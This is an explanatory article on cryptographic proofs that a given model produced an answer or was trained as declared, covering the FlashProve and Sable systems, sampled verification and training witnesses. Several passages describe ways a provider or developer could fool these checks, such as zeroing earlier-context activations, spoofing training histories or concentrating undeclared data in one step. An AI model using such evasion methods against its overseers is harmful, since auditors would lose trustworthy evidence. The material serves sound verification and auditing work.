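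GKR works on a *circuit*, which breaks the computation into layers of additions and multiplications. Each operation takes two values from the layer before, so a sumcheck about one layer ends with two claims about the layer before it, at points $u$ and $v$. Unless these are merged, the number of claims doubles at every layer. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) merges them by having the prover send both values, $V(u)$ and $V(v)$. The verifier then picks a random $\lambda$ and asks for a proof of the single value $V(u) + \lambda V(v)$. Because the prover sent both values before it knew $\lambda$, it can't make two errors cancel except by luck.

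Peng and colleagues observe that many proof systems for neural networks use sumcheck or GKR because the networks are already built in layers. In the original GKR, operations could read only from the layer before, so a circuit would have had to pass the weights for a late layer through all the earlier ones. According to Qu and colleagues, newer versions let each layer read its weights directly from the committed inputs.

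### Whole numbers

A field has no decimals, so the prover first has to quantise the model. Qu and colleagues write a real number $x$ as

$$x = S(q - z),$$

where $q$ is an integer, $S$ is a scale and $z$ is an offset. With a scale of 0.01 and no offset, 0.37 becomes 37 and 1.25 becomes 125. Their product is 4,625, but on a scale of 0.0001. To return to the original scale, the model divides by 100 and rounds to 46. Without this step, the numbers would grow with every layer.

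*Sable* uses scales that are powers of two. It stores weights as integers from −127 to 127 and uses up to 24 bits for the running activations. Each row of activations and each column of weights has a single scale, so a dot product is an exact sum of integers and the model rounds only once, at the end.

A circuit of additions and multiplications can't round a number directly. Instead, the prover supplies the rounded number and proves that it is correct. To show that 4,625/100 rounds to 46, the prover shows that $4{,}625 + 50 - 100 \times 46$, which is 75, lies between 0 and 99. Using 45 or 47 would give a result outside that range.

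Square roots work the same way. To check that the rounded square root of 50 is 7, it is enough to confirm that 4 × 50 = 200 lies between $13^2 = 169$ and $15^2 - 1 = 224$. Qu and colleagues reduce each division or square root to one such *range check*, whereas some earlier systems needed thousands of equations to prove a single division.

### Lookup tables

Other functions are harder to check by arithmetic. *Softmax*, which a language model uses to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. *Activation functions*, which each layer applies to its outputs, often contain exponentials too. But once the inputs are integers in a limited range, someone can compute every possible output in advance and publish a table. The prover then uses a *lookup argument* to show that each input-output pair it used is in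 the table.

One such argument, LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 3 and 2 again. Then

$$\frac{1}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-3} + \frac{1}{Z-2} = \frac{2}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-3}.$$

The left side has a fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry used, whose numerator is the number of times that entry was looked up. If the prover had looked up 5, the left side would contain $1/(Z-5)$, which no choice of counts on the right could match. The verifier tests the equation at a random $Z$. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, forming a tree of additions that GKR can prove. For a table of pairs $(x, y)$, the verifier picks a random $\beta$ and treats each pair as the single number $x + \beta y$.

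*Sable* combines all its fixed tables into one with $2^{26}$ rows, about 67 million. It also uses lookups for range checks, so it checks that a number is from 0 to 99 by looking it up in a list of those numbers. For softmax, the model first subtracts each score from the highest in its row. If a prover claimed too low a maximum, at least one difference would be negative, and its lookup would fail because the table contains no negative inputs. A separate lookup shows that the maximum is one of the actual scores, so the prover can't claim one that is too high.

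Larger ranges need larger lookup tables, and the range checks in zkGPT can cover more than $2^{32}$ values. Qu and colleagues therefore use Lasso, a lookup argument that splits each number into pieces and checks them in much smaller tables. For GeLU, GPT-2's activation function, they use a simpler formula that approximates it instead of a table.

### Staying below the modulus

In a field of 97 elements, 26 and 123 are the same number. If the prover had claimed the layer's output was 123, every check in the example would have passed. A proof system must therefore guarantee that no number in the computation gets large enough to *wrap around* the modulus.

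The simplest way to keep values from wrapping around is to use a prime much larger than any number in a transformer. zkGPT and an earlier system, zkLLM, use primes of about 255 bits, but each field element then takes up several machine words, which slows down the arithmetic. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime. *Sable* uses a 31-bit prime, about 2.13 billion, so an element fits in a single 32-bit word. A long dot product of 8-bit integers can reach a quarter of that prime and a softmax total can reach half, so the designer has to prove a limit on the values at every step.

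*Sable* gives an example of what could happen otherwise. One step scales the sum of a row's squares by a power of two to bring it between 16,384 and 65,535. If the sum is 130,050, an honest prover divides by 4 and gets 32,512. A dishonest prover could multiply by 16,384 instead, which gives the modulus plus 32,767. Since arithmetic in the field keeps only the remainder, 32,767 would look like a valid result, and the model would then scale the row wrongly by a factor of about 256. *Sable* prevents this with an extra lookup that lets the prover scale up only sums below 65,536.

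Lookup arguments can wrap around as well. If a prover uses the same invalid value $p$ times, where $p$ is the modulus, LogUp adds $p$ copies of the same fraction, which total zero. This would be hard to exploit with a large prime, but for a 16,384-token text *Sable* needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times its modulus. It therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own counts.

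### Replacing the verifier's choices with a hash

So far the verifier has picked every random point, which makes the proof interactive. In 1986 Fiat and Shamir proposed computing the points with a hash function instead. After writing down $g$, the prover hashes the claim, the weight commitment and the coefficients 6, 10 and 4, and derives the point from the digest. It then continues as if a verifier had picked that point. Anyone who receives the proof can recompute the hashes and confirm that the prover used the right points.

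The *Fiat–Shamir transform* works because the prover has to fix its message before it can learn the point. If the prover changes a coefficient, it gets a different point. The hash has to cover everything the proof depends on, including the claim, or the prover could adjust whatever was left out after seeing the point.

Hashing does let a dishonest prover retry in secret, whereas a verifier who caught a lie would end the conversation. In the field of 97 elements, a liar with a 2/97 chance per attempt would succeed after about 49 tries on average. The chance of error therefore has to be tiny even after an enormous number of attempts. *Sable* reports a chance of error of $2^{-103}$ per attempt, so a prover who tried $2^{60}$ hashes would succeed with probability at most $2^{-43}$, about 1 in 9 trillion.

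### Hiding the weights

Sumcheck by itself is not zero-knowledge (ZKProof, 2020). In the two-weight example, the verifier knows that the activations are 3 and 5, so it can divide $g(0) = 6$ by 3 and $g(1) = 20$ by 5 to get both weights, 2 and 4.

The prover can prevent this by adding a random polynomial, called a *mask*. Working modulo 97, suppose it picks $m(X) = 20 + 31X + 50X^2$, commits to it and announces that $m(0) + m(1) = 24$. The verifier replies with a random number, say 5. The two then run sumcheck on

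$$m(X) + 5g(X) = 50 + 81X + 70X^2,$$

whose values at 0 and 1 should add up to $24 + 5 \times 26$, or 57 modulo 97. They do. Because the prover picked $m$ at random, these coefficients tell the verifier nothing about $g$ except the sum it was already told. The multiplier stops the prover from hiding a lie in the mask. If it claimed 27 for $g$, it would have to misstate the mask's sum by just the right amount to compensate, and it would have to do so before learning the multiplier.

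The value 16 from the weight commitment still reveals something about the weights, since two such values would determine the line. To prevent this, the prover can commit to $2 + 2X + cX(1 - X)$ instead, with a random $c$. The extra term is zero at 0 and 1, so the weights stay the same, but the value at 7 becomes $16 - 42c$, which could be anything. The product of the two polynomials is now a cubic, so the mask has to be a cubic too. A commitment that the prover opens many times needs many such terms. Qu and colleagues say that masking polynomials can make zkGPT zero-knowledge in a similar way.

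### Where the time and memory go

An ordinary server spends most of its time on matrix products, but proving them takes relatively little computation. Once the verifier has picked its random points, the prover's extra work grows with the size of the two matrices, not with the number of multiplications needed to compute their product. Qu and colleagues reduce this work further. Because quantised weights are small, the prover can compute all the multiples of a random value that it might need by repeated addition and then look them up. For one matrix in GPT-2, they estimate that this and related shortcuts make the work about ten times faster.

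The small steps between the products take more effort. Qu and colleagues found that range checks were the bottleneck and that nearly all of them come from rounding, so where possible they merge neighbouring steps and round once at the end. Computing a standard deviation would normally involve rounding the mean, the variance and the square root, but they check only the final result. This can't increase the rounding error and often reduces it. Merging isn't worthwhile next to an exponential, whose table needs an integer as its input.

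Attention is the other large source of work, because every token is compared with every earlier one. With 64 layers and 40 attention heads per layer, Qwen2.5-32B computes about 340 billion exponentials for a 16,384-token text. These make up nearly half of the lookups in *Sable*'s proof, and doubling the length of the text would quadruple their number.

The prover also has to commit to the rounded values and other results it supplies. For the same text, *Sable* commits to about 600 billion numbers, which would take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. To avoid storing them all, it goes through the model twice. On the first pass, it commits to one layer at a time and keeps only the numbers that pass between layers. It can't start proving until the second pass, because the random $Z$ for the lookups has to come after all the commitments. On the second pass, which runs backwards, it computes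 each layer's numbers again and proves them. The prover therefore never has to hold more than one layer's numbers in full, but *Sable* still needs up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory besides the GPU's own.

The Fiat–Shamir transform adds a different kind of delay. Each random point depends on the prover's previous message, so the prover can't work on later rounds in advance, and its processors may sit idle. Qu and colleagues reduce this delay by checking many layers in parallel. The prover has already committed to the rounded results, so no check has to wait for another to produce its inputs. *Sable*'s proofs involve about a million random points, so it computes the hashes that generate them on the GPU to avoid sending data back and forth.

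### Proofs over approximate arithmetic

All these systems prove exact integer computations, while most providers serve models that use floating-point numbers. A proof that tolerated small errors could apply to the original model and wouldn't depend on the order in which a GPU did its additions.

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues took a first step in this direction with *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, presented at EUROCRYPT in May 2026. Their protocol proves that a sum is *close* to a claimed value. The verifier accepts discrepancies up to a tolerance $\delta$ in each round, and is likely to reject any claim whose error $\Delta$ is much larger than $\delta$.

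The difficulty is that a liar no longer needs its polynomial to agree exactly with the honest one at the random point. It only has to come close, and it can reduce its error a little in every round until the remainder falls within the tolerance. For a polynomial with $v$ variables and degree $d$ in each, Bitan and colleagues show that the chance of success is at most

$$\frac{vd}{|S|} + 2^v \left( \frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta} \right)^{1/c_d},$$

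where $S$ is the set from which the verifier picks its points and $c_d$ is roughly $2d$ if the protocol uses complex numbers. The first term is the same as in ordinary sumcheck, and the second is the price of tolerating errors.

For two lists of about a billion numbers, the tolerance has to be $2^{111}$ times smaller than the error to catch a liar half the time, and $2^{227}$ times smaller to reduce the chance that the liar escapes to one in a billion. Bitan and colleagues suggest that provers could use a chip's ordinary floating-point instructions. But a standard 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 bits of precision, and language models usually run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so each value would have to be spread over several machine numbers.

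The Fiat–Shamir transform requires even more precision, because a liar can retry each round until it makes some progress. By the paper's bound, reducing the chance of error to $2^{-100}$ per round for the same two lists would take a gap of about 6,000 bits. Bitan and colleagues conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would give the same security without the extra precision.

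They also left open how to chain their protocol through the layers of a circuit, which Das and colleagues have since worked out. The new protocol proves that a claimed output is within a chosen distance of the result the circuit would give without rounding. Das and colleagues keep every random point on the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can control the errors, and calculate how strict each check must be, starting from the input layer. The number of bits they need grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

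Both papers are theoretical and present no running system. Bitan and colleagues say that a complete non-interactive proof would also need a polynomial commitment that tolerates errors. Both protocols handle only additions and multiplications, so softmax and activation functions would need polynomial approximations or a new kind of lookup. As of late 2026, anyone who wants to prove a language model's computation still has to convert the model to integer arithmetic first.

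## Can a provider prove which model produced an answer?

Once a model runs on whole numbers, its provider can make an exact claim about an answer and prove it. In *Sable*, the claim is

$$y = F(W, x, r).$$

Here $W$ is the set of weights fixed by a public commitment, $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is a seed for any random choices and $y$ is the answer. $F$ is the program that runs the model, and it specifies how to round each number, how to pick each token and when to stop.

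The rule for picking tokens is part of the claim because the weights alone don't determine an answer. With *greedy* decoding, the program always takes the token with the highest score, but chat services often pick partly at random. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "no" 30% and "maybe" 10%. The program assigns "yes" the range from 0 to 0.6, "no" 0.6 to 0.9 and "maybe" 0.9 to 1. It then derives a number from the seed, say 0.72, and picks "no". If the provider chose the seed, it could try thousands of them and send the answer it liked best, with a valid proof. *Sable* therefore derives the seed from a random value that the user supplies.

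The claim does not specify when or where the computation was done. A provider could draft an answer with a small model and then run the large one over it, as with fingerprints of activations. Song regards this as legitimate if every token in the final answer follows the large model's rule. Ordinary servers also do this to save time, a technique called *speculative decoding*, and the user gets an answer the large model could have written itself.

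### From image classifiers to a 400-billion-weight model

In 2021, zkCNN used the sumcheck protocol to prove the outputs of convolutional networks, which are often used to classify images. In 2024, ZKML translated models into circuits for an existing general-purpose proof system. The same year, zkLLM handled language models with up to 13 billion weights and took less than fifteen minutes per inference, according to the history in *Sable*. zkGPT, which Qu and colleagues published in 2025, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, a far smaller model. DeepProve, from 2026, aims to prove every token that a model generates in response to a prompt, and its developers call it the first system to do so efficiently.

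Proofs about much larger models were possible but very slow. A system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the only earlier proof of that model. The timing comes from Anthropic, whose system competes with VerInf.

On 11 August 2026, Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding. The company said that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels its measurements "alpha results" from a single H100 GPU and calls two limitations temporary: texts can have at most about 16,000 tokens, and the matrix multiplications use integers. Infobae gives the company's reported speed as 53 to 77 tokens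 per second. Attestable had not published its code by November, so outsiders couldn't test the speed or look for flaws in the proofs.

### FlashProve and Sable

FlashProve and *Sable* are easier to assess because their code is public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Researchers from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and several companies, including StarkWare, which builds zero-knowledge proof systems for blockchains, tested FlashProve on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4-bit weights. Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai wrote *Sable*, whose main test used Qwen2.5-32B.

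The two systems prove quite different things. The speeds in the table are the developers' own measurements, on different GPUs.

| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion weights, all used for each token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | By default one, the greedy choice after the text; optionally the whole reply, by a looser rule | The whole reply |
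| Random sampling | Not checked | Checked against the seed |
| End of the reply | Not checked | Checked |
| Secrecy | Hides the weights but not the architecture | Not zero-knowledge |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second, for 24 requests at once | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 44 per second |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB (141 MB) for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
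| Commitment to the weights | Takes 39 minutes and lasts for at most 688,127 batches | Anyone can recompute it; lasts for any number of proofs |
| GPU time | 72 to 94 times that of an ordinary server reading the same text | 41 to 50 times that of its own integer server |

### How much of the reply a proof covers

A language model that reads a finished text predicts the next token at every position. One pass over a prompt and its reply therefore gives the predictions needed to check every token of the reply. By default, a FlashProve proof uses only the last prediction and confirms a single token. To cover a 200-token reply this way, the provider would need 200 proofs, each for a text one token longer than the one before.

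The optional setting checks the whole reply with one proof. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that it made no measurable difference to speed. But it gives the user a weaker guarantee because it accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice, and the guarantee gets weaker the further down the ranking a token may be. A small model trained to imitate a large one will often produce the large model's first choice or a token ranked close behind it, so a lenient rule might accept some of the small model's replies.

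FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so a provider that uses it can't show that it picked tokens fairly. The provider could steer an answer towards one product by repeatedly picking whichever plausible token favours that product. In *Sable*, the user's random value and the model's scores together determine every token, so the provider can't steer the answer this way.

Providers can also save money by cutting answers short. A model normally ends its reply by producing an end token. If the full reply would have run to 500 tokens and the provider stops after 300, those 300 match the model's output exactly. FlashProve accepts them as a shorter reply. A proof from *Sable* also covers the rule for stopping.

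FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, which is much shorter than many conversations. Any instructions that the service adds before the user's message also count toward this limit. Providers often keep these instructions secret, but the checker needs the prompt as well as the reply and the commitment, Infobae reports. Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to hide the instructions by putting them inside the proof, along with the model's private reasoning. The same commitment fixes both the instructions and the weights in advance.

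Proving time also grows faster than text length. *Sable* took 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total.

### Speed, delay and price

FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick is a mixture of experts, so the prover's work grows only with the part of the network that each token uses. FlashProve supports only models of this type. Two other design choices matter, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The prover keeps the weights in ordinary memory and sends them to the GPU a piece at a time, so it needs only one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. It also works on finished replies in batches instead of following the server token by token.

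Batching makes each user wait longer for a proof. A batch of 24 requests takes about 221 to 226 seconds, so a user could read the reply immediately but would wait nearly four minutes for the proof. Handling one request at a time reduces the speed from 111 to 17 tokens per second, but a full 1,024-token proof is ready in about a minute. Batches of 64 reached 123 tokens per second, though Razzaq notes that this setting is described as unreliable on 80-gigabyte GPUs in Anthropic's guide.

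At 110 tokens per second per H100, a provider handling a billion tokens a day would need about 105 H100s for the proofs alone. The proofs would take up about 18 terabytes a day, thousands of times as much space as the text they cover.

The overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to reading text with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. If Maverick reads three to five times faster than it writes, as many models do, proving a long reply would take about 15 to 30 times as much GPU time as writing it.

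*Sable* puts the price of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or about $16 per million tokens. It reports a lower overhead than FlashProve, 41 to 50 times, but against a different baseline, an integer server built for the same paper. If that server is slower than vLLM, the overhead relative to vLLM would be higher.

A fairer comparison divides the time by the number of weights each token uses. By that measure, *Sable* estimates that FlashProve on Maverick is about as fast as Sable's prover on models that use all their weights for every token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, Sable's prover took 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve. FlashProve's times also include hiding the weights, although its texts are shorter. *Sable* reports that its prover is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than the older zkLLM.

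A provider could use less GPU time by proving only some of its answers. Both systems work from the finished text, so users could receive their answers first and then choose at random which ones to have proved. If a provider substituted another model for 10% of its answers, users who requested proofs of 50 random answers would have a 99.5% chance of catching it. Proving one answer in a hundred would slightly less than double the GPU time if the baseline is the time vLLM takes to read the text, and would add proportionally much less if the baseline is the time it takes to write it. The provider would have to keep every prompt, seed and answer until users had chosen.

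### What the proofs reveal

FlashProve suits developers who keep their weights secret, but its proofs reveal the model's architecture, including its size, which some companies treat as confidential. The time taken to make a proof could also reveal something about the weights. According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledges this risk, which the current version doesn't address. The commitment also lasts for only about 16 million requests, in batches of 24.

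*Sable* is for models whose weights are public, so a user could also check an answer by running the model again. For a 32-billion-weight model, that takes a powerful GPU or a long wait, whereas checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core and doesn't require the weights. But the user has to download 141 megabytes for a few pages of text, which is why *Sable* describes its proofs as suitable for auditors.

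Recursion could make the proofs smaller. The prover would check its own large proof, then make a second, shorter proof that the check had succeeded, and send only that. The second layer could also hide the weights. Most of the checking is hashing, which *Sable* reduced from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million in preparation for recursion. *Sable* also includes a circuit that proves each hash step in 2.8 microseconds, which would add about 12 seconds for the whole check. Other parts of the recursive layer don't exist yet.

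### The proved model and the served model

Both systems prove integer models, which sometimes choose different tokens from the floating-point models that providers usually serve. With greedy decoding, *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions in WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's integer version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of WikiText-2 texts and at 9.4% in another.

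One different token can change the rest of a reply. If the models disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout. The real chance is probably higher, because a model's next-word predictions tend to be more certain in its own replies than in an encyclopedia article. Still, Ticong reports that when Anthropic's researchers took 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point server, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider could not have proved any of those replies under a strict greedy rule. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a provider substituted another model if it serves the floating-point version.

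Different tokens don't necessarily make worse answers, so *Sable* also measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of tokens in contention at each step when a model predicts a text (lower is better). The integer version's perplexity was 8.3% higher. About a third of that increase came from storing queries and keys as 8-bit integers. A model multiplies these two sets of numbers to determine how much attention each token gets. For the newer Qwen3 models, *Sable* adjusted how the two sets share the scale of their product. This removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B, without adding work to the proof.

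Both integer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Many users would accept a loss of that size. According to *Sable*, Anthropic ran no such tests for FlashProve, so its token disagreements are weak evidence of whether the integer Maverick gives worse answers.

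The simplest solution is to serve the integer model to everyone. The proof then covers exactly the answer the user received, but the user has to know that the provider committed to a converted model and how well that model performs. For an open model, *Sable* supplies a program that always converts the same weights the same way, so anyone can repeat the conversion. The provider would have to give up its existing serving software, which engineers have spent years making fast.

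If a provider keeps the floating-point server and relies on proofs that sometimes fail, each failure also reveals a little about the model's hidden intermediate numbers, because whether a proof succeeds depends on them. Song argues that however rare the failures are, someone who sends enough prompts can learn something the proof was supposed to hide.

### Proving a sample of the served computation

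Song tries to avoid the integer model altogether. Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is not an Anthropic project. It leaves the floating-point server as it is and proves less about each answer:

1. While the server writes a reply, extra software records the inputs and outputs of its main operations, such as matrix multiplications.
2. After the reply, a separate program commits to this record.
3. A hash of the commitment selects operations at random, favouring those that took the most computation. It also selects some of the points where the model picked a token.
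4. For each selected operation, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the recorded output is within rounding error of the right result for the recorded inputs.

Each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't accumulate from one layer to the next. The system can therefore accept an honest server's floating-point results without allowing large errors.

The guarantee is much weaker than that of a full proof. With the default settings, a user can rule out only that at least half the computation was wrong or that at least half the tokens broke the sampling rule. The checks fall into three groups of 105. If half the operations in a group are wrong, weighted by the computation they require, all 105 checks miss them with probability $2^{-105}$. A dishonest provider that prepared $2^{64}$ versions of the record would still have only about one chance in two trillion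 that any of them passed the checks. Detecting cheating on a tenth of the computation would require the provider to prove 2,073 checks instead of 315, about 6.6 times as much work.

Song argues that the loose threshold is acceptable because common ways of saving money corrupt most of the computation. A reply from a cheaper model would fail at every operation. When Song reduced the precision of all the matrix multiplications, 68% of the computation fell outside the permitted error. This rose to 100% when a failed operation also counted as a failure for closely connected ones.

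Song describes some ways of cheating that would pass the checks. One is to replace the model's internal numbers for the earlier part of a conversation with zeros, starting at a certain layer. The later layers are then correct for their recorded inputs, because multiplying zeros correctly gives zeros. In an 80-layer model, a provider that did this from the sixth layer on could skip about 92% of the computation for that earlier text, while only about 4% would count as wrong. Song calls this attack exotic because nobody would compute this way except to fool the checks, and hasn't measured how it affects the answers. Treating it as exotic may be reasonable for a provider that only cuts corners, but a determined cheat could learn the attack from the paper.

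Providers could also ignore earlier tokens that barely affect the result. In tests with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a server that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could have skipped 34% to 55% of the computation without exceeding the rounding error. Recording one more value from each attention calculation reduced this to between 19% and 37%.

Song's largest experiment tested the permitted errors on five models, and all of the about 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert calculations from honest runs stayed within them. The experiments with actual proofs were smaller. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU and occupied 8 MiB. It used 153 checks and relied on an outside source for the random numbers. Song also made a proof about Qwen3-30B-A3B in 1.49 seconds while the model ran on an ordinary vLLM server,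 but that proof covered a narrower statement and made public the pieces of the weights it checked. Nobody has yet shown that the method is practical for proving whole replies from a large secret model.

### From prototype to service

An obvious use for these proofs is checking companies that route requests to other companies' models. The developer would publish the commitment and attach a proof to each answer, and the router would pass the answer and proof to the user. A router that substituted a cheaper model couldn't make a valid proof for the developer's commitment. The user would need to get that commitment from the developer, because a dishonest router could supply a commitment to the substitute model instead.

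An evaluator could ask for proofs during a safety test, and users could later check that their answers came from the same committed weights. This would expose a developer that secretly used a more expensive model to get better test results. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* mentions this possibility and adds that a software company could prove that an advanced cybersecurity model had examined its code for weaknesses.

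Anthropic also suggests that regulators could require providers to serve only approved models, or check that chips were serving models and not training new ones. Constantin connects this with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to "pace the frontier". Proofs of individual answers would help show that a provider was serving approved models, but only for answers that someone asked to have proved. To check that chips were not training new models, a regulator would also have to know how many chips the company had and what they were doing when they were not producing answers.

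Developers have their own reasons to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that they could reveal tampering by insiders or by someone who had broken into a server. It also reports that Anthropic had publicly committed to developing a "prototype of provable inference" that would tie outputs to a specific set of weights. FlashProve fulfils that commitment, which was only for a prototype. Anthropic presents the work as "intermediate progress", and Ticong notes that the code's page describes it as an unmaintained research artefact.

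UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reported that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory planned to deploy FlashProve. In November 2026, paying Claude users still had to trust Anthropic's statement about which model had answered.

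## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A proof that an answer came from committed weights leaves open where the weights came from. A developer that claims to have trained only on licensed text has to prove something about the training run as well. In full, the claim is

$$W_T = \mathrm{Train}(W_0, D, s), \quad C_W = \mathrm{Com}(W_T; r), \quad C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D; \rho).$$

$W_0$ is the starting weights, $D$ the dataset, $s$ a random seed and $W_T$ the weights after $T$ steps. $\mathrm{Train}$ is a declared procedure that fixes settings such as the number of examples in each batch. $C_W$ and $C_D$ are the published commitments to the finished weights and the dataset, and the random values $r$ and $\rho$ hide what the commitments contain.

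The developer has to declare the initial weights and the random seed because the same data can produce many different models. Training usually begins from random weights, and the seed also determines the order of the training data. A developer that could choose these afterwards might search for a combination that supported a false claim about how it trained the model.

### A million dependent steps

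A model with a single weight can illustrate a training step. Suppose the model multiplies its input by its weight, 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The *forward pass* runs the model and gets 6, which is 3 too low. The *backward pass* computes how fast the squared error changes as the weight changes. This rate, called the *gradient*, is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The developer multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, say 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight, giving a new weight of 2.18 for the next step.

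In a large model, the backward pass has about two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on the same text. For most language models, the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also keeps two running averages for every weight. A false value in either average would affect later steps, so a proof has to cover the averages too.

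Commitments also become a burden. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment is tolerable once per model, but training changes the weights at every step. Training also needs more precision than inference when the arithmetic uses whole numbers. If a model stores its weights to the nearest 0.01, an update of 0.001 rounds to zero, and the model never learns from it.

The largest runs take up to millions of steps, and each one depends on the step before.

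### Repeating parts of a run

The earliest practical schemes did not use cryptographic proofs of the computation. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, has the developer save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at regular intervals, and record which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps to the next and compares the results, accepting small differences because GPUs round differently. To save work, it repeats only the intervals where the weights changed most. The scheme was mainly meant to settle who had trained a model. A thief would have the finished weights but no training history, and Jia and colleagues expected that inventing a plausible one would take as much computation as training.

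That expectation was wrong. Other researchers soon produced false histories that passed the check, and in 2023 Fang and colleagues found ones that took less computation to produce and worked across many of the check's settings. Because the check tolerated rounding differences, it could accept steps that no real training had produced. A dishonest developer could also predict which parts of the training the verifier would repeat. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

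*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces *proof-of-training-data*, which is evidence of which data a developer used to train a model. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and must derive the order of the data from a seed it can't freely choose, which rules out many invented histories. Before repeating any training steps, the verifier can run a test that takes little compute. Language models briefly memorize text they were just trained on better than other text, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it.

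The test is much better at revealing missing data than extra data. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can remember all the declared text as expected and still have learned from other data. In their experiments, the test could not reliably detect added text.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed the rounding problem in 2024 with *optimistic verifiable training*. The customer accepts the trainer's work unless an auditor, who repeats the whole run, gets a different result. If that happens, the trainer and auditor search their saved states for the first disagreement, much as in Verde. To make honest runs match, the trainer computes in higher precision than it needs and rounds each intermediate result, so two types of GPU nearly always get the same number. If a value is so close to a rounding boundary that it could be rounded either up or down, the trainer records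 which it did and the auditor does the same.

With this method, training runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU matched exactly for GPT-2 and an image model with 23 million weights. The auditor still has to see all the data and repeat all the training, which few people could afford for a large model.

### A checker on the developer's own machine

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, moves the re-running to the developer's machine. A checking program runs beside the training code and does the following at each step:

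1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's averages, along with hashes of the batch of data.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and averages.
3. It hashes these records to decide whether to repeat the step. In the tests it repeated 1% of steps, and the developer couldn't know which ones until the results were on record.
4. If it repeats the step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results.
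5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it replaces after every signature.

The chain of records, called a *witness*, lets a verifier check the run on one processor core. A developer could hide data, such as a secret text, in the update code itself, so the system compiles the update into a self-contained file and measures its size.

Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the fingerprint multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed random directions and hashes the totals. For the weights 1, 2 and 3 and the direction (2, 3, 6), the total is 2 + 6 + 18 = 26. Changing any one weight changes the total, but a cheat could change two without changing the total, because 4, 0 and 3 also give 26. With 50 directions, a cheat would have to change at least 51 weights in the same row to keep every total the same. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the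 answers of a model with 100 million weights, using their knowledge of the directions, and the fingerprint detected every attempt.

In Liu and Sharma's own tests, their system lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2 billion weights. It also almost always detected undeclared text in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread that text evenly through the run, so it affected many steps. If 1% of steps were repeated, a developer that put all the undeclared text into one step would escape detection 99% of the time, although the model might learn less from it.

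The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these test results. When the program repeats a step, it compares the fingerprint, the optimiser's averages and one randomly chosen weight. If someone cheated by altering 51 weights out of 100 million while keeping the fingerprint and averages the same, the chance of catching the change would be about 1 in 200 million. Experiments would be needed to show whether such a small change could do any harm.

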